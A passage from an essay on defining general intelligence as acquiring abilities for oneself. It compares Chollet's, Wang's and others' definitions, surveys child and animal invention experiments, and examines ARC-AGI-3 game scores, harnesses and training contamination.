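Now suppose a developer builds 90 of the 100 bits into a system before training. Its priors are 0.9 and it needs only 0.1 of experience. The difficulty is at most 0.1, because only 10 bits were missing at the start. So the system's score is at most 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.1, even though it does the task as well as the others. If the developer had built in the whole solution, the difficulty and the score would both be zero.

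Finally, a pupil could do the same exercises as the quick learner but get the last 50 bits from a lecture by someone who can already do the task. Its numbers would be the same as the quick learner's.

| Learner | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Chollet's score | Does the ability count under the acquisition definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Slow learner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.26 | Yes |
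| Pupil | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | No, or only in part |
| Prepared system | 0.1 at most | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 at most | Hardly, since the developer supplied most of it |

### Where the two definitions part

Chollet's measure and the acquisition definition agree about the prepared system and about a student that only reproduces complete solutions. If the training exercises already require everything that the test will require, the shortest program for the exercises will also pass the test, so the difficulty and the score are both zero. Chollet's measure therefore already discounts reproduced content according to how much of the solution the exercises contain.

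The two definitions differ on whether it matters that a learner was taught. Chollet's formula counts information from any source as experience. He says that a course of training can represent either teaching or a learner's own exploration, and the formula does not distinguish them. It can also penalise a learner that had no teacher. A child who taught herself to ride a bicycle on every kind of road might later take a riding test that contained nothing unfamiliar. The formula would set the test's difficulty at zero for her, although nobody had shown her how to ride.

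By contrast, a slow learner can score badly on Chollet's definition and well on this one. A doctor might need thirty years of records to find the cause of a disease that has baffled everyone else. That is a lot of experience, but she has done something that a quick pupil may never be able to do. Chollet's definition is the better guide only for predicting who will be ready soon, such as within a month.

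A more serious problem with Chollet's formula is that Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a computation takes. AlphaZero started with the rules of chess, so by this measure it had nearly the whole solution before its first game. Its priors were close to 1, so its score for chess must be close to 0.

Chollet might not object. He says a program that plays tic-tac-toe by running through every possible game does not generalize at all, since nothing about the game is uncertain. The acquisition definition can still give AlphaZero credit for what it worked out from the rules. Chollet does suggest that other versions of his definition could take computing time into account, but they would favor systems that use less of it rather than give credit for the computation.

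### Learning with too little

The acquisition definition needs a limit on resources as well, since otherwise a blind search through every possible program would satisfy it.

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) builds such a limit into his definition of intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". His online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, contrasts intelligence with instinct. An instinctive system always gives the same solution to the same problem, as an ordinary computer program does. An intelligent system changes its solutions as it gains experience, although it never has all the knowledge, time or memory needed to find the best one. Wang therefore reserves the word "intelligence" for the general capability to acquire skills, and calls the results "skill" or "expertise".

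Wang argues that if we met aliens, we could not expect them to have our skills, because they would have evolved in a different environment. To find out whether they were intelligent, we would have to see whether they could adapt to a new one. This is a good argument against defining intelligence by a list of human tasks, but it supports the acquisition definition as much as it supports his own.

Wang's definition doesn't exclude teaching, since lessons are a kind of experience, so the pupil would easily qualify. *What is Meant by AGI?* (2024), which also makes learning a condition of intelligence, comes closer to the exclusion clause. It discusses the "AI effect", people's habit of deciding that a problem didn't need real intelligence once a machine has solved it. It argues that they have a reason, because they look back and find that human developers solved the problem and the machine never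 acquired the knowledge for itself. But the only remedy it proposes is to require learning. A machine that learned the developers' solution from examples would meet that condition, and people might still feel that the developers had solved the problem.

Legg and Hutter consider a clause about limited resources "either superfluous, or wrong". It is superfluous if every possible system has limited resources anyway, and wrong if someone could build a machine without such limits, because it would be odd to call so powerful a machine unintelligent. They add that a rat with human powers of learning would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

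The example of the rat shows that intelligence is not the same as learning efficiency. Limits on time and data still matter, since a rat that needed a billion years to learn what a child learns in an afternoon would not be as intelligent as the child. The acquisition definition can include such limits, so that intelligence depends on which abilities a system can acquire within them. Systems that acquire the same abilities within the limits would then count as equally intelligent, even if one learned them faster.

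*Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a published reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, as people do when they call an animal or a human expert intelligent. That seems right, because a system might keep changing its behaviour in response to experience without getting good at anything. The acquisition definition already excludes such a system, since it requires a lasting ability.

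### Speed of adaptation

Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv would drop the word "general". In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they propose that AI research aim instead for a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

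They consider their definition closest to Chollet's but criticise his on two grounds. Chollet concedes that human intelligence is "general" only in a limited sense, which they call a contradiction in terms. They also reject his view that researchers should measure AI against people. They point out that Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever but is weak compared with a modern computer. Systems that improve by playing against themselves or exploring simulations can surpass people without imitating them.

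The complaint about the word "general" is fairly weak, because something can be general within a range, as a general hospital is, and Chollet says which range he means. The complaint about human standards is stronger, since a test of only human tasks would overlook a system that learned quickly in other areas. But Chollet says there is no reason to assume that machines could not learn more efficiently than people or over a wider range.

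Goldfeder and colleagues also dismiss universal intelligence as unachievable, because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. They appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is better than any other on average over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter already answered this objection in 2007. The theorem applies when all problems count equally, but their formula gives simple environments more weight. Universal intelligence is also a matter of degree, so it can be a useful measure even if no system can reach the maximum.

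Speed is an awkward measure if the source of an ability matters, because copying is usually the fastest way to acquire one. A student model that learns a skill from its teacher by distillation may need a tiny fraction of the time the teacher took by trial and error, so the student would look far more adaptable to a tester who only timed them. Requiring a system to outperform people helps a little, since it cannot copy from people an ability that none of them has. But it could still copy one from another machine, or combine the best methods of several experts.

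The result also depends on whether we measure learning speed by time or by the number of examples. A program that plays a million games overnight learns in little time but needs many games. For the hospital with a new disease, patients are scarce, so a program that needs a week of computing to learn from ten of them is better than one that learns in a minute from ten thousand.

### What anyone can calculate

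Nobody can calculate universal intelligence or Chollet's score exactly, because both depend on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. No program can compute this length for every string. A computer can keep finding shorter programs, but in general it can't determine how much shorter the shortest one is.

The choice of programming language can also turn an easy task into a hard one in Chollet's formula, as Gurevich (2024) shows in *On a measure of intelligence*. Suppose the fraction for difficulty in one language is 1 bit over 100 bits, or 0.01. If every program is a million bits longer in another language, the fraction becomes 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, which is almost 1, although the task has not changed. A carefully chosen language with little built into it would avoid such extreme cases. Legg and Hutter admit a similar weakness in their measure,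 since a different language can change which of two agents has the higher universal intelligence.

They suggest replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that takes account of a program's running time as well as its length. José Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure in the C-Test, where the task is to continue a sequence. For example, the series a, d, g, j (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, and the series a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter g) has a complexity of 12. People have taken the test, with plausible results, but it measures only how well they spot patterns, because they can't act on anything and see what happens.

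Wang's definition has no formula for calculating a system's intelligence in isolation, but it provides a way to rank similar systems. If everything else is equal, the system that adapts faster is more intelligent, and one that is more intelligent than *m* out of *n* comparable systems has a degree of intelligence of *m*/*n*. This ranking can't compare a dog with a chess program. Speed of adaptation is the easiest of these quantities to measure, since it requires only a task and a clock. However, Goldfeder and colleagues leave open which tasks are useful enough to include, and that choice could change which system ranks first.

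Chollet also has a practical method that avoids the uncomputable terms. The tester chooses systems that start with similar knowledge, sets a skill level they can all reach, and compares how much experience each one needs to reach it. His ARC puzzles apply this idea. To adapt the method to the acquisition definition, a tester would also have to control where the experience comes from, by replacing any teacher who already has the ability with a similar source that lacks it.

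## Would human beings meet the definition?

People are the only beings that everyone agrees are generally intelligent, so a definition that excluded them would be wrong. *What General Intelligence Requires* describes this as working from a sample of one. The acquisition definition might exclude them, because people get most of their abilities from one another. An adult who can tie her shoelaces, read, cook rice and do long division probably invented none of these skills. If people rarely acquire abilities without a source, requiring that no other system supplied an ability may leave out most of what makes them intelligent.

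### What people owe to one another

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues studied how the minds of children too young for school differ from those of apes. They gave the same sixteen tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze or solving a problem after watching a demonstration.

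| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children did better than the apes in only one half of the test, whereas they should have done better in both if people were simply cleverer at everything. Their largest lead was in learning from a demonstration. Tomasello and Moll (2010) add that the data contained no general factor, meaning that individuals who did well at some tasks did not tend to do well at the rest. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that children are specially equipped to learn from others, and that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills.

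The comparison is weaker evidence about adults. The children were toddlers, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and people's ability to solve problems alone may keep growing long after apes' ability has stopped. The children also beat both kinds of ape at three physical tasks that required judging a cause before touching anything. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the special human ability may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

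The primatologist Christophe Boesch objected that such experiments put apes at a disadvantage, partly because the apes were captive and had to learn from human demonstrators. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* (Kalan and Tennie, 2026) reports that apes still did not copy actions when the demonstrators were trained apes, but leaves open whether apes ever copy a technique of their own accord.

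Other experiments measure how hard it is for children to invent something. In one task, a child can win a sticker by bending one end of a straight pipe cleaner into a hook and using it to lift a small bucket out of a tall, transparent tube. *Making tools isn't child's play* (Beck, Apperly and colleagues, 2011) found that children aged three to five consistently failed to invent the hook, and that practice with the materials beforehand did not help. Only 7% of four- to five-year-olds and 36% of five- to six-year-olds succeeded alone. *Why do children lack flexibility when making tools?* (Cutting) gives a figure of just over half at age eight and 80% at ten. Yet almost all the children who failed could make a hook after watching an adult make one. Bushman children in southern Africa, who have fewer ready-made tools, did about as well as Western children. *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending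 and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)* (2018) reports that some orangutans have also invented the hook.

*Is tool-making knowledge robust over time and across problems?* (Beck, Cutting and colleagues, 2014) reports a later version of the experiment that gave help in stages. Unaided, 16% of five- to six-year-olds made a hook. The experimenter then showed the rest a finished hook, and 43% of them worked out how to make one. Half of those still stuck succeeded after watching the experimenter bend a pipe cleaner. On the graded reading of the exclusion clause, a child who saw only the finished hook deserves some of the credit, because she had to find the method herself.

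The children's learning was lasting but narrow. None of the four- to five-year-olds made a hook unaided at first, but three months later 71% made one without further help. But in another experiment, children who had learned to make a hook from a pipe cleaner could not use the idea to build one from pieces of wooden rod.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has made the broadest case that human intelligence depends on learning from others. He studies cumulative culture, in which people keep earlier inventions and add to them until they have something no single person could have invented. As *What General Intelligence Requires* summarises his account, people differ from other animals because they copy accurately enough for knowledge to build up over generations. He concludes that a society's "collective brain", rather than the individual mind, adapts to new conditions.

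One of Henrich's examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate nardoo, a fern that the local Aboriginal people knew how to prepare safely. The explorers did not follow the same steps, and although they ate plenty of it, they grew weaker and died. But *Complexity and technological evolution* (2017) calls such stories indirect evidence, because explorers may fail for lack of motivation or resources as well as for lack of ability. Burke and Wills were starving and had little time to experiment. The paper suggests that individuals may be able to reinvent most technologies but have no need to do so.

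### Abilities that nobody taught

Deaf children provide some of the best evidence that people can acquire a major ability without taking it from anyone. Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans lived apart from one another in hearing families and had no shared sign language. A new school in Managua then brought many of them together. The teachers concentrated on spoken Spanish and had little success, but the children began to sign to one another. Each new group of young pupils developed the signing further, into what is now called Nicaraguan Sign Language.

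In 2004 Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek compared signers who had joined this community at different times. The signers watched a cartoon in which a cat swallows a bowling ball and rolls down a steep street, then described it. Hearing Nicaraguans who gestured as they spoke showed the rolling and the descent in a single movement, which is how the event looks. The oldest signers often did the same. Those who had joined later more often made one sign for rolling and another for going down. Breaking events into parts that can be recombined is a basic feature of language, and the later signers did it much more than the people they had learned from.

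Some deaf children have no signing community and invent gestures, called homesign, to communicate with their hearing families. In 1998 Susan Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander compared homesigners in the United States and Taiwan. The children combined their gestures in consistent orders, and these orders resembled one another more than they resembled those of the children's own mothers, so the mothers' gestures can't have been the source of the pattern. The likeness suggests that some of the pattern is a prior, a preference that all children inherit. But no child is born with a sign for "jar" or "open", and the homesigners had to build up a stock of signs and learn to use them. Their systems were also much simpler than a full language, which in Nicaragua took a community and several generations of pupils to develop.

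Benson-Tilsen's example of a child who forms the concept of a chair before learning the word also has some experimental support. In 1993 Paul Quinn, Peter Eimas and Stacey Rosenkrantz showed photographs of different cats to infants aged three and four months. When the infants then saw a new cat beside a dog, they looked longer at the dog, which suggests that they grouped the new cat with the earlier ones. They were too young to have learned the category from words. The experimenters used their own knowledge of cats to choose the photographs, but a camera left running in a cattery could have supplied the same information. So the infants formed the category themselves, although the experiment does not show that they retained it after the session.

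Children also improve on what adults teach them. In 1977 Guy Groen and Lauren Resnick taught preschool children to add by counting out both numbers and then counting the total. After much practice, about half of them began counting on from the larger number. For 2 + 5, they would count "six, seven". Nobody in the experiment had shown them this quicker method. *Where innovations flourish* (2020) describes similar inventions at younger ages. Infants learning to walk find their own ways of using supports, and a two-year-old who doesn't know how to say "turn it on" may say "button it".

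### Testing for reinvention

Researchers who study animals have a method for finding out which behaviours animals must copy from others. *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures* (Tennie, Bandini and colleagues, 2020) describes the "zone of latent solutions", everything that members of a species can come to do without copying how others do it. To test whether a behaviour belongs to the zone, researchers find animals that have never seen it and give them the materials and a reason to use them, but no demonstration. If the behaviour appears anyway, the animals did not need to copy it.

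A chimpanzee that does what it has just seen another do may not be copying. Tennie and colleagues describe an experiment in which some chimpanzees saw another spit water into a tube until a peanut floated to the top, while others only saw a person pour water in from a bottle. The two groups spat water into the tube at similar rates. Seeing the water rise may have prompted them to try, but they evidently did not need to see the spitting. *Spontaneous reoccurrence of “scooping”, a wild tool-use behaviour, in naïve chimpanzees* (2017) reports another test, in which chimpanzees in two separate groups reinvented a wild chimpanzee technique for scooping with a tool.

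Reindl, Beck and colleagues (2016) applied the method to people in *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes’ tool-use behaviours*. Because children learn about real tools so early, the researchers turned twelve kinds of tool use by wild apes into unfamiliar games. In one, based on dipping for honey, a child had to use a stick to get paint out of a tube. Fifty children aged two to three and a half each tried four of the games, with one to three minutes for each. Children used the tool correctly in eleven of the twelve games and succeeded in 32% of the trials. Their success rate was 44% in games based on common ape behaviours and 19% in those based on rare ones. Toddlers can evidently work out some uses for a stick on their own, although most of them can't invent a hook.

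Two studies from 2024 used the method to look for skills that animals can learn but not invent. van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, worked with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia:

1. They gave each group a box that released peanuts if a chimpanzee fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer, held it open while putting the ball in, and let the drawer close.
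2. They left the boxes in place for three months with about 75 balls nearby. No chimpanzee solved the problem, although many tried.
3. They trained one female from each group, which took eight sessions of about twenty minutes.
4. They let the others watch her during 39 two-hour sessions over two months.

Fourteen of the other chimpanzees learned to work the box, each after seeing it done at least nine times. Those who had watched more solutions tended to learn sooner. The evidence is incomplete because recordings of hundreds of earlier attempts were lost in a theft at the university. The researchers also could not tell whether the chimpanzees had copied the technique or had learned only which objects mattered and then worked out the rest.

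In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) gave bumblebees a box in which they had to push a blue tab aside before they could push a red one and reach sugar water. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened any. The researchers could train demonstrators only by putting an extra reward under the blue tab at first. Fifteen untrained bees then foraged beside a demonstrator, and five of them learned to open the box without receiving the extra reward. These five may not have imitated their demonstrators, because the demonstrators all squeezed past both tabs in a single movement, and a bee following closely behind would have made the same movement itself.

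Bumblebees can also learn without a demonstrator. In an earlier experiment by the same team, thirteen bees in two colonies worked out how to open a box that needed only one push. So even an insect has a little of the capacity that the acquisition definition describes, though with far less breadth than the definition requires.

The method comes close to a working test of the exclusion clause, but its two possible results are not equally strong. If a naive animal does something new, copying was unnecessary. If no animal does it, they may have needed more time. The bee experiment is fairly convincing on this point, since a bumblebee spends only about eight days of its life foraging on average, but three months is a small part of a chimpanzee's life. (The boxes stayed in the enclosures for another eight months, and the keepers never found a ball inside, but nobody was monitoring the attempts.)

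A positive result also doesn't show that the animal learned anything. Tennie and colleagues include yawning in the zone of latent solutions because nobody has to copy a yawn, but yawning is a prior. To apply the acquisition definition, a tester would also have to show that the animal lacked the ability at first and kept it after gaining it.

### Imitation and innovation in children and machines

In a 2023 paper, Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and the psychologist Alison Gopnik used a similar distinction to compare children with language models. They contrasted imitation, which passes on what people already know, with innovation, which requires finding out something about the world. They compared language models to writing, printing and libraries, which all let people learn from other people. Children imitate too, but they also test their ideas by acting on things and seeing what happens.

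In one of their experiments, the problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot with a round base or a stove. The ruler is more closely associated with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. Children aged three to seven and adults usually chose the teapot. The language models of the time were nearly as good as people at saying which objects belong together, but worse at choosing an object for an unusual use. The models also did badly at working out which objects made a machine light up, even when given descriptions of the relevant trials.

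These results come from models that are long out of date, and later models soon narrowed the gap. In 2025 Lan Pan, Hanbo Xie and Robert Wilson tested models on a computer game in which players discover new things by combining old ones, such as water and earth. Most of the models discovered less than people did, but OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length, discovered more. Another 2025 study, by Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues, again used machines that light up. The models did well when any one of several objects was enough to switch the machine on, but worse when it needed two together. Adults have the same bias, and young children have less of it. Much stronger models have since appeared, so neither result shows a limit on what machines can do.

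The teapot experiment was not a strong test of innovation, because it offered three objects to choose from, and choosing is much easier than inventing. In the hook experiments, most children as young as four picked a ready-made hook over a straight wire, but few could think of making one. A model might also work out the single correct choice from what people have written about teapots. Gopnik's distinction is still useful, but young children are less inventive, and machines less limited to imitation, than the 2023 results suggested.

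### Is learning from others the core of human intelligence?

If Henrich is right, the exclusion clause leaves out what made people so successful. A supporter of the acquisition definition could answer that the definition concerns what people can do, not what they usually do. Copying is quicker and safer than inventing, so people copy even when they could work things out alone. Van Leeuwen and colleagues similarly say that people absorb behaviours from their culture that each of them could have worked out.

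This answer needs evidence of discovery, since otherwise anyone could claim that the imaginary pupil, who learns only what others already know, has a hidden talent for invention. There is plenty of evidence from several unrelated areas that people make discoveries. Homesigners invent ways to communicate, toddlers find uses for sticks, and preschool children find quicker ways to add.

Adults sometimes do much more. Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who could not read any language, saw that white settlers used marks on paper to send messages. He spent years devising a way to write Cherokee, and around 1821 he completed a system with a separate character for each syllable. The settlers had shown him that writing was possible, and he borrowed the shapes of some of their letters. But English letters do not stand for syllables, so he had to find the principle of his system himself.

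Few people achieve anything comparable, but the definition requires only abilities that are new to the person, so ordinary people qualify. The hook experiments show only that the capacity is modest in young children given about a minute to use it.

Another answer is that general intelligence belongs to a society rather than a person. No individual could design and build a moon rocket from nothing, but humanity did, and no other system supplied the method. Teaching would then not count as transfer, because it happens inside the society, much as one part of a brain passes information to another.

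But a society might gain new abilities even if none of its members could discover anything. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* (2026) describes experiments in which people build a basket for carrying rice or a wheel that has to roll down a track. Each generation tends to adopt the designs that worked best, and the designs gradually improve. In principle, the improvements could begin as copying mistakes, as long as people kept the lucky ones. A society of imitators could then meet the definition, so calling humanity generally intelligent would leave open whether any particular person is. The homesigners are also a problem for this view, because each of them invented a system without a society that already used one. How well a society acquires new abilities is a reasonable question, but it is separate from how well its members do.

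Someone who finds both answers evasive could add skilled social learning to the definition. This has some appeal, since toddlers far outdid apes at learning from a demonstration, and learning that way takes thought. A child who watches an adult bend a pipe cleaner into a hook has to work out what the hook is for, because the adult does not put it in the tube.

But it is hard to see how to add it. If a system could qualify either by discovering abilities or by learning them from others, the exclusion clause would have no effect, and the definition would be little more than Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity". If a system had to do both, a being that could work out anything for itself but could not follow a demonstration would fail. Members of an intelligent species that lived alone might be like that. Social learning also does not by itself show general intelligence, since five bumblebees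 learned from others to open a box that no bee had opened alone.

Skill at learning from others may still be evidence of the capacity to learn alone, at least in animals. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, found that Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, were better at solving problems than the more solitary Bornean species when both were kept in similar zoo conditions. This fits the hypothesis that evolution improves both kinds of learning together because they share some mechanisms, although comparing only two species can't rule out other explanations. A language model did not evolve in this way, so its skill at learning from people is much weaker evidence that it could learn without them.

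## Can unfamiliar games test for it?

A tester could find out whether a language model can learn without people by giving it something to learn that nobody has written about. A newly invented game would work, as long as the designers kept it secret and the player had to work out the rules by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up, has built 135 such games for a test called ARC-AGI-3. The best AI models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and almost 100% by September.

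### The earlier puzzles

Chollet introduced the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in the 2019 paper that contains his formula for learning efficiency. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, but the rules use only "core knowledge", such as the ideas of an object or of symmetry, which people are born with or pick up very early. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, OpenAI's models took four years to go from 0% to 5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes instead of thirty seconds. The winning score in the foundation's yearly contest on these puzzles rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25%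 in 2026, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

The foundation kept the test puzzles secret but came to doubt that this was enough. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, a secret puzzle will probably resemble one the model has practised. In the technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation says it believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not. When it gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think the puzzles as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours, the model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC puzzles use for those numbers.

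### A game without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. Models get a short prompt telling them they are playing a game and should try to win. They have to discover what the shapes are, what the keys do and what counts as winning. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

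The designers made every game by hand and tried to leave out anything a player could have learned from human culture. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and green never means "go". To check whether two games were different enough, the designers asked if one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too alike. This test is a rough, practical version of comparing Kolmogorov complexity.

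Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses another 55 to test commercial models and reserves the last 55 for its contest. The hidden games are harder, and their mechanics have little in common with those of the public ones, so practising on the public games should help less than it did with the puzzles.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave the human score as 100%. About ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before, and the designers kept a game if at least two of them finished it, so the score doesn't mean that a typical person can finish every game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public games. All ten players finished the easiest, but only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest. Across all the public games, players finished in 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%.

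### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many moves a player needs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule for each level:

level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

"Human moves" is the median number of moves among the people who finished the level. An AI that needs twice as many moves as the median person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A level score can't go above 115%, which limits how much one lucky shortcut can make up for low scores on other levels. Level 2 has twice the weight of level 1, level 3 has three times the weight, and so on.

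Suppose that an AI plays a game with five levels and gets stuck on the last.

| Level (and weight) | Human moves | AI moves | Level score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 5.5 and the weights to 15, so the AI gets 5.5/15, or about 37%, for the game. It could not have scored more than 10/15, or about 67%, however quickly it had finished the first four levels. The final result is the average score across all the games.

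The score counts only moves in the game, so it measures how much a player learns from a given amount of experience. It penalises blind search, which takes many moves, but does not penalise a model for computing at length before each move.

### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models, at 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still below 1% some weeks later. Scores then rose quickly. The table shows results with two harnesses (software that gives a model memory, tools and a way to act). The foundation's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long.

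| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually needed about as many moves as a person. It had expected people to keep needing fewer moves even after machines could finish the games.

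The comparison is slightly unfair to both sides. The median leaves out everyone who failed the level, so on hard levels Astra was compared with the better players. But the foundation paid people $5 for each game they finished and nothing for saving moves, and pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than thinking. Astra's run also cost roughly $340 per hidden game, while people received about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

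Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand it made up as it played. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan to change the lengths of two coloured mechanisms in three steps. Other notes recorded where the controls were and what each one did. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, saw this as vindication, having argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He added that the key question was how robust the ability is.

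People have used similar shorthand for centuries, so the notation is probably not a new ability. The discoveries recorded in it are better evidence of one, since Astra could not have read the rules of a hidden game anywhere.

### Did the model learn, or did the harness help?

Astra's score rose by 37 points when the harness preserved its reasoning, so it is reasonable to ask how much of the achievement belongs to the model. OpenAI had already looked into this in July, because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves when the record grew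 too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, still below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester.

Chollet accepted such settings as fair if developers had not made them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer could use them, according to The Decoder. That seems right under the acquisition definition too. The memory software gave Sol something any learner needs, but it did not transfer any skill at playing games, because it would have helped just as much if the engineers who wrote it had been bad at them.

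The 99.9% score is the better guide to what Astra can learn. The lower score measures how well it does when it has to choose what to write down before it loses the rest. Extra reasoning doesn't explain the difference, because Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and it now reports both scores.

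Some harnesses provide more than memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models work like physicists by writing a game's rules as a program, checking the program's predictions against what happened, and using it to plan. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games. Fable also played any game on which Opus scored below 80, and the researchers kept the better result. The harness gave the models a general method of investigation that scientists already had, but the models still had to find the rules of each game.

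Nvidia's system, AVO, raised Claude Opus 5's score on the public games from about 30% to 100%, finishing all 183 levels. Nvidia had first used AVO to speed up programs for its graphics chips, and connected the same agent to the games through different tools (NVIDIA, 2026). AVO keeps a lasting memory, runs code and has a supervisor that can step in when progress stalls. Nvidia concluded that the design of the whole system mattered, not just the model. This suggests that the learner is Opus and AVO together. The definition still works if we judge them together and AVO contains no methods for winning these games.

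That condition is hard to check for games that anyone can study. To show that a public score proves little, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves. It also tested a harness from Duke University. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, so Opus could evidently read the grids and enter moves, but the harness left it at 0% on another. Astra's 99.9% is stronger evidence because it comes from hidden games and a harness with no strategies for playing them.

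### Could training have supplied the skill?

A model may have practised exploring games of this kind before the test. The foundation released three preview games in July 2025, which gave developers plenty of time to generate thousands of similar ones. The foundation calls this "domain-specific overfitting" and tries to keep it out of the official scores, but no one can tell from a score alone what a developer used in training.

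An entry in the 2026 contest shows how much a system can do without training on the test games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a freely available model that ran without internet access on a single graphics card. It tested guesses about a game in short bursts of moves, then saved the rules it had confirmed, the guesses it had ruled out and any useful scripts. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Frieder had not trained a separate program to explore, but one of the versions entered switched after six hours to a model adjusted by reinforcement learning, so practice may have contributed here too.

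Practice at exploring unfamiliar games would not by itself disqualify a model, since the exclusion clause doesn't apply to the capacity to learn. If a model has learned how to investigate such games and then works out a new one, no other system supplied its ability to play that game. Many of the people in the foundation's study had presumably played video games before, too.

After enough practice games, a test game may hardly be new to a model. A model that has played ten thousand games with sliding blocks and rotating arms might only need to recognise which of them it is facing. To check that its games are new, the foundation compares them with one another and with existing video games, but it can't compare them with games that a developer generated in private.

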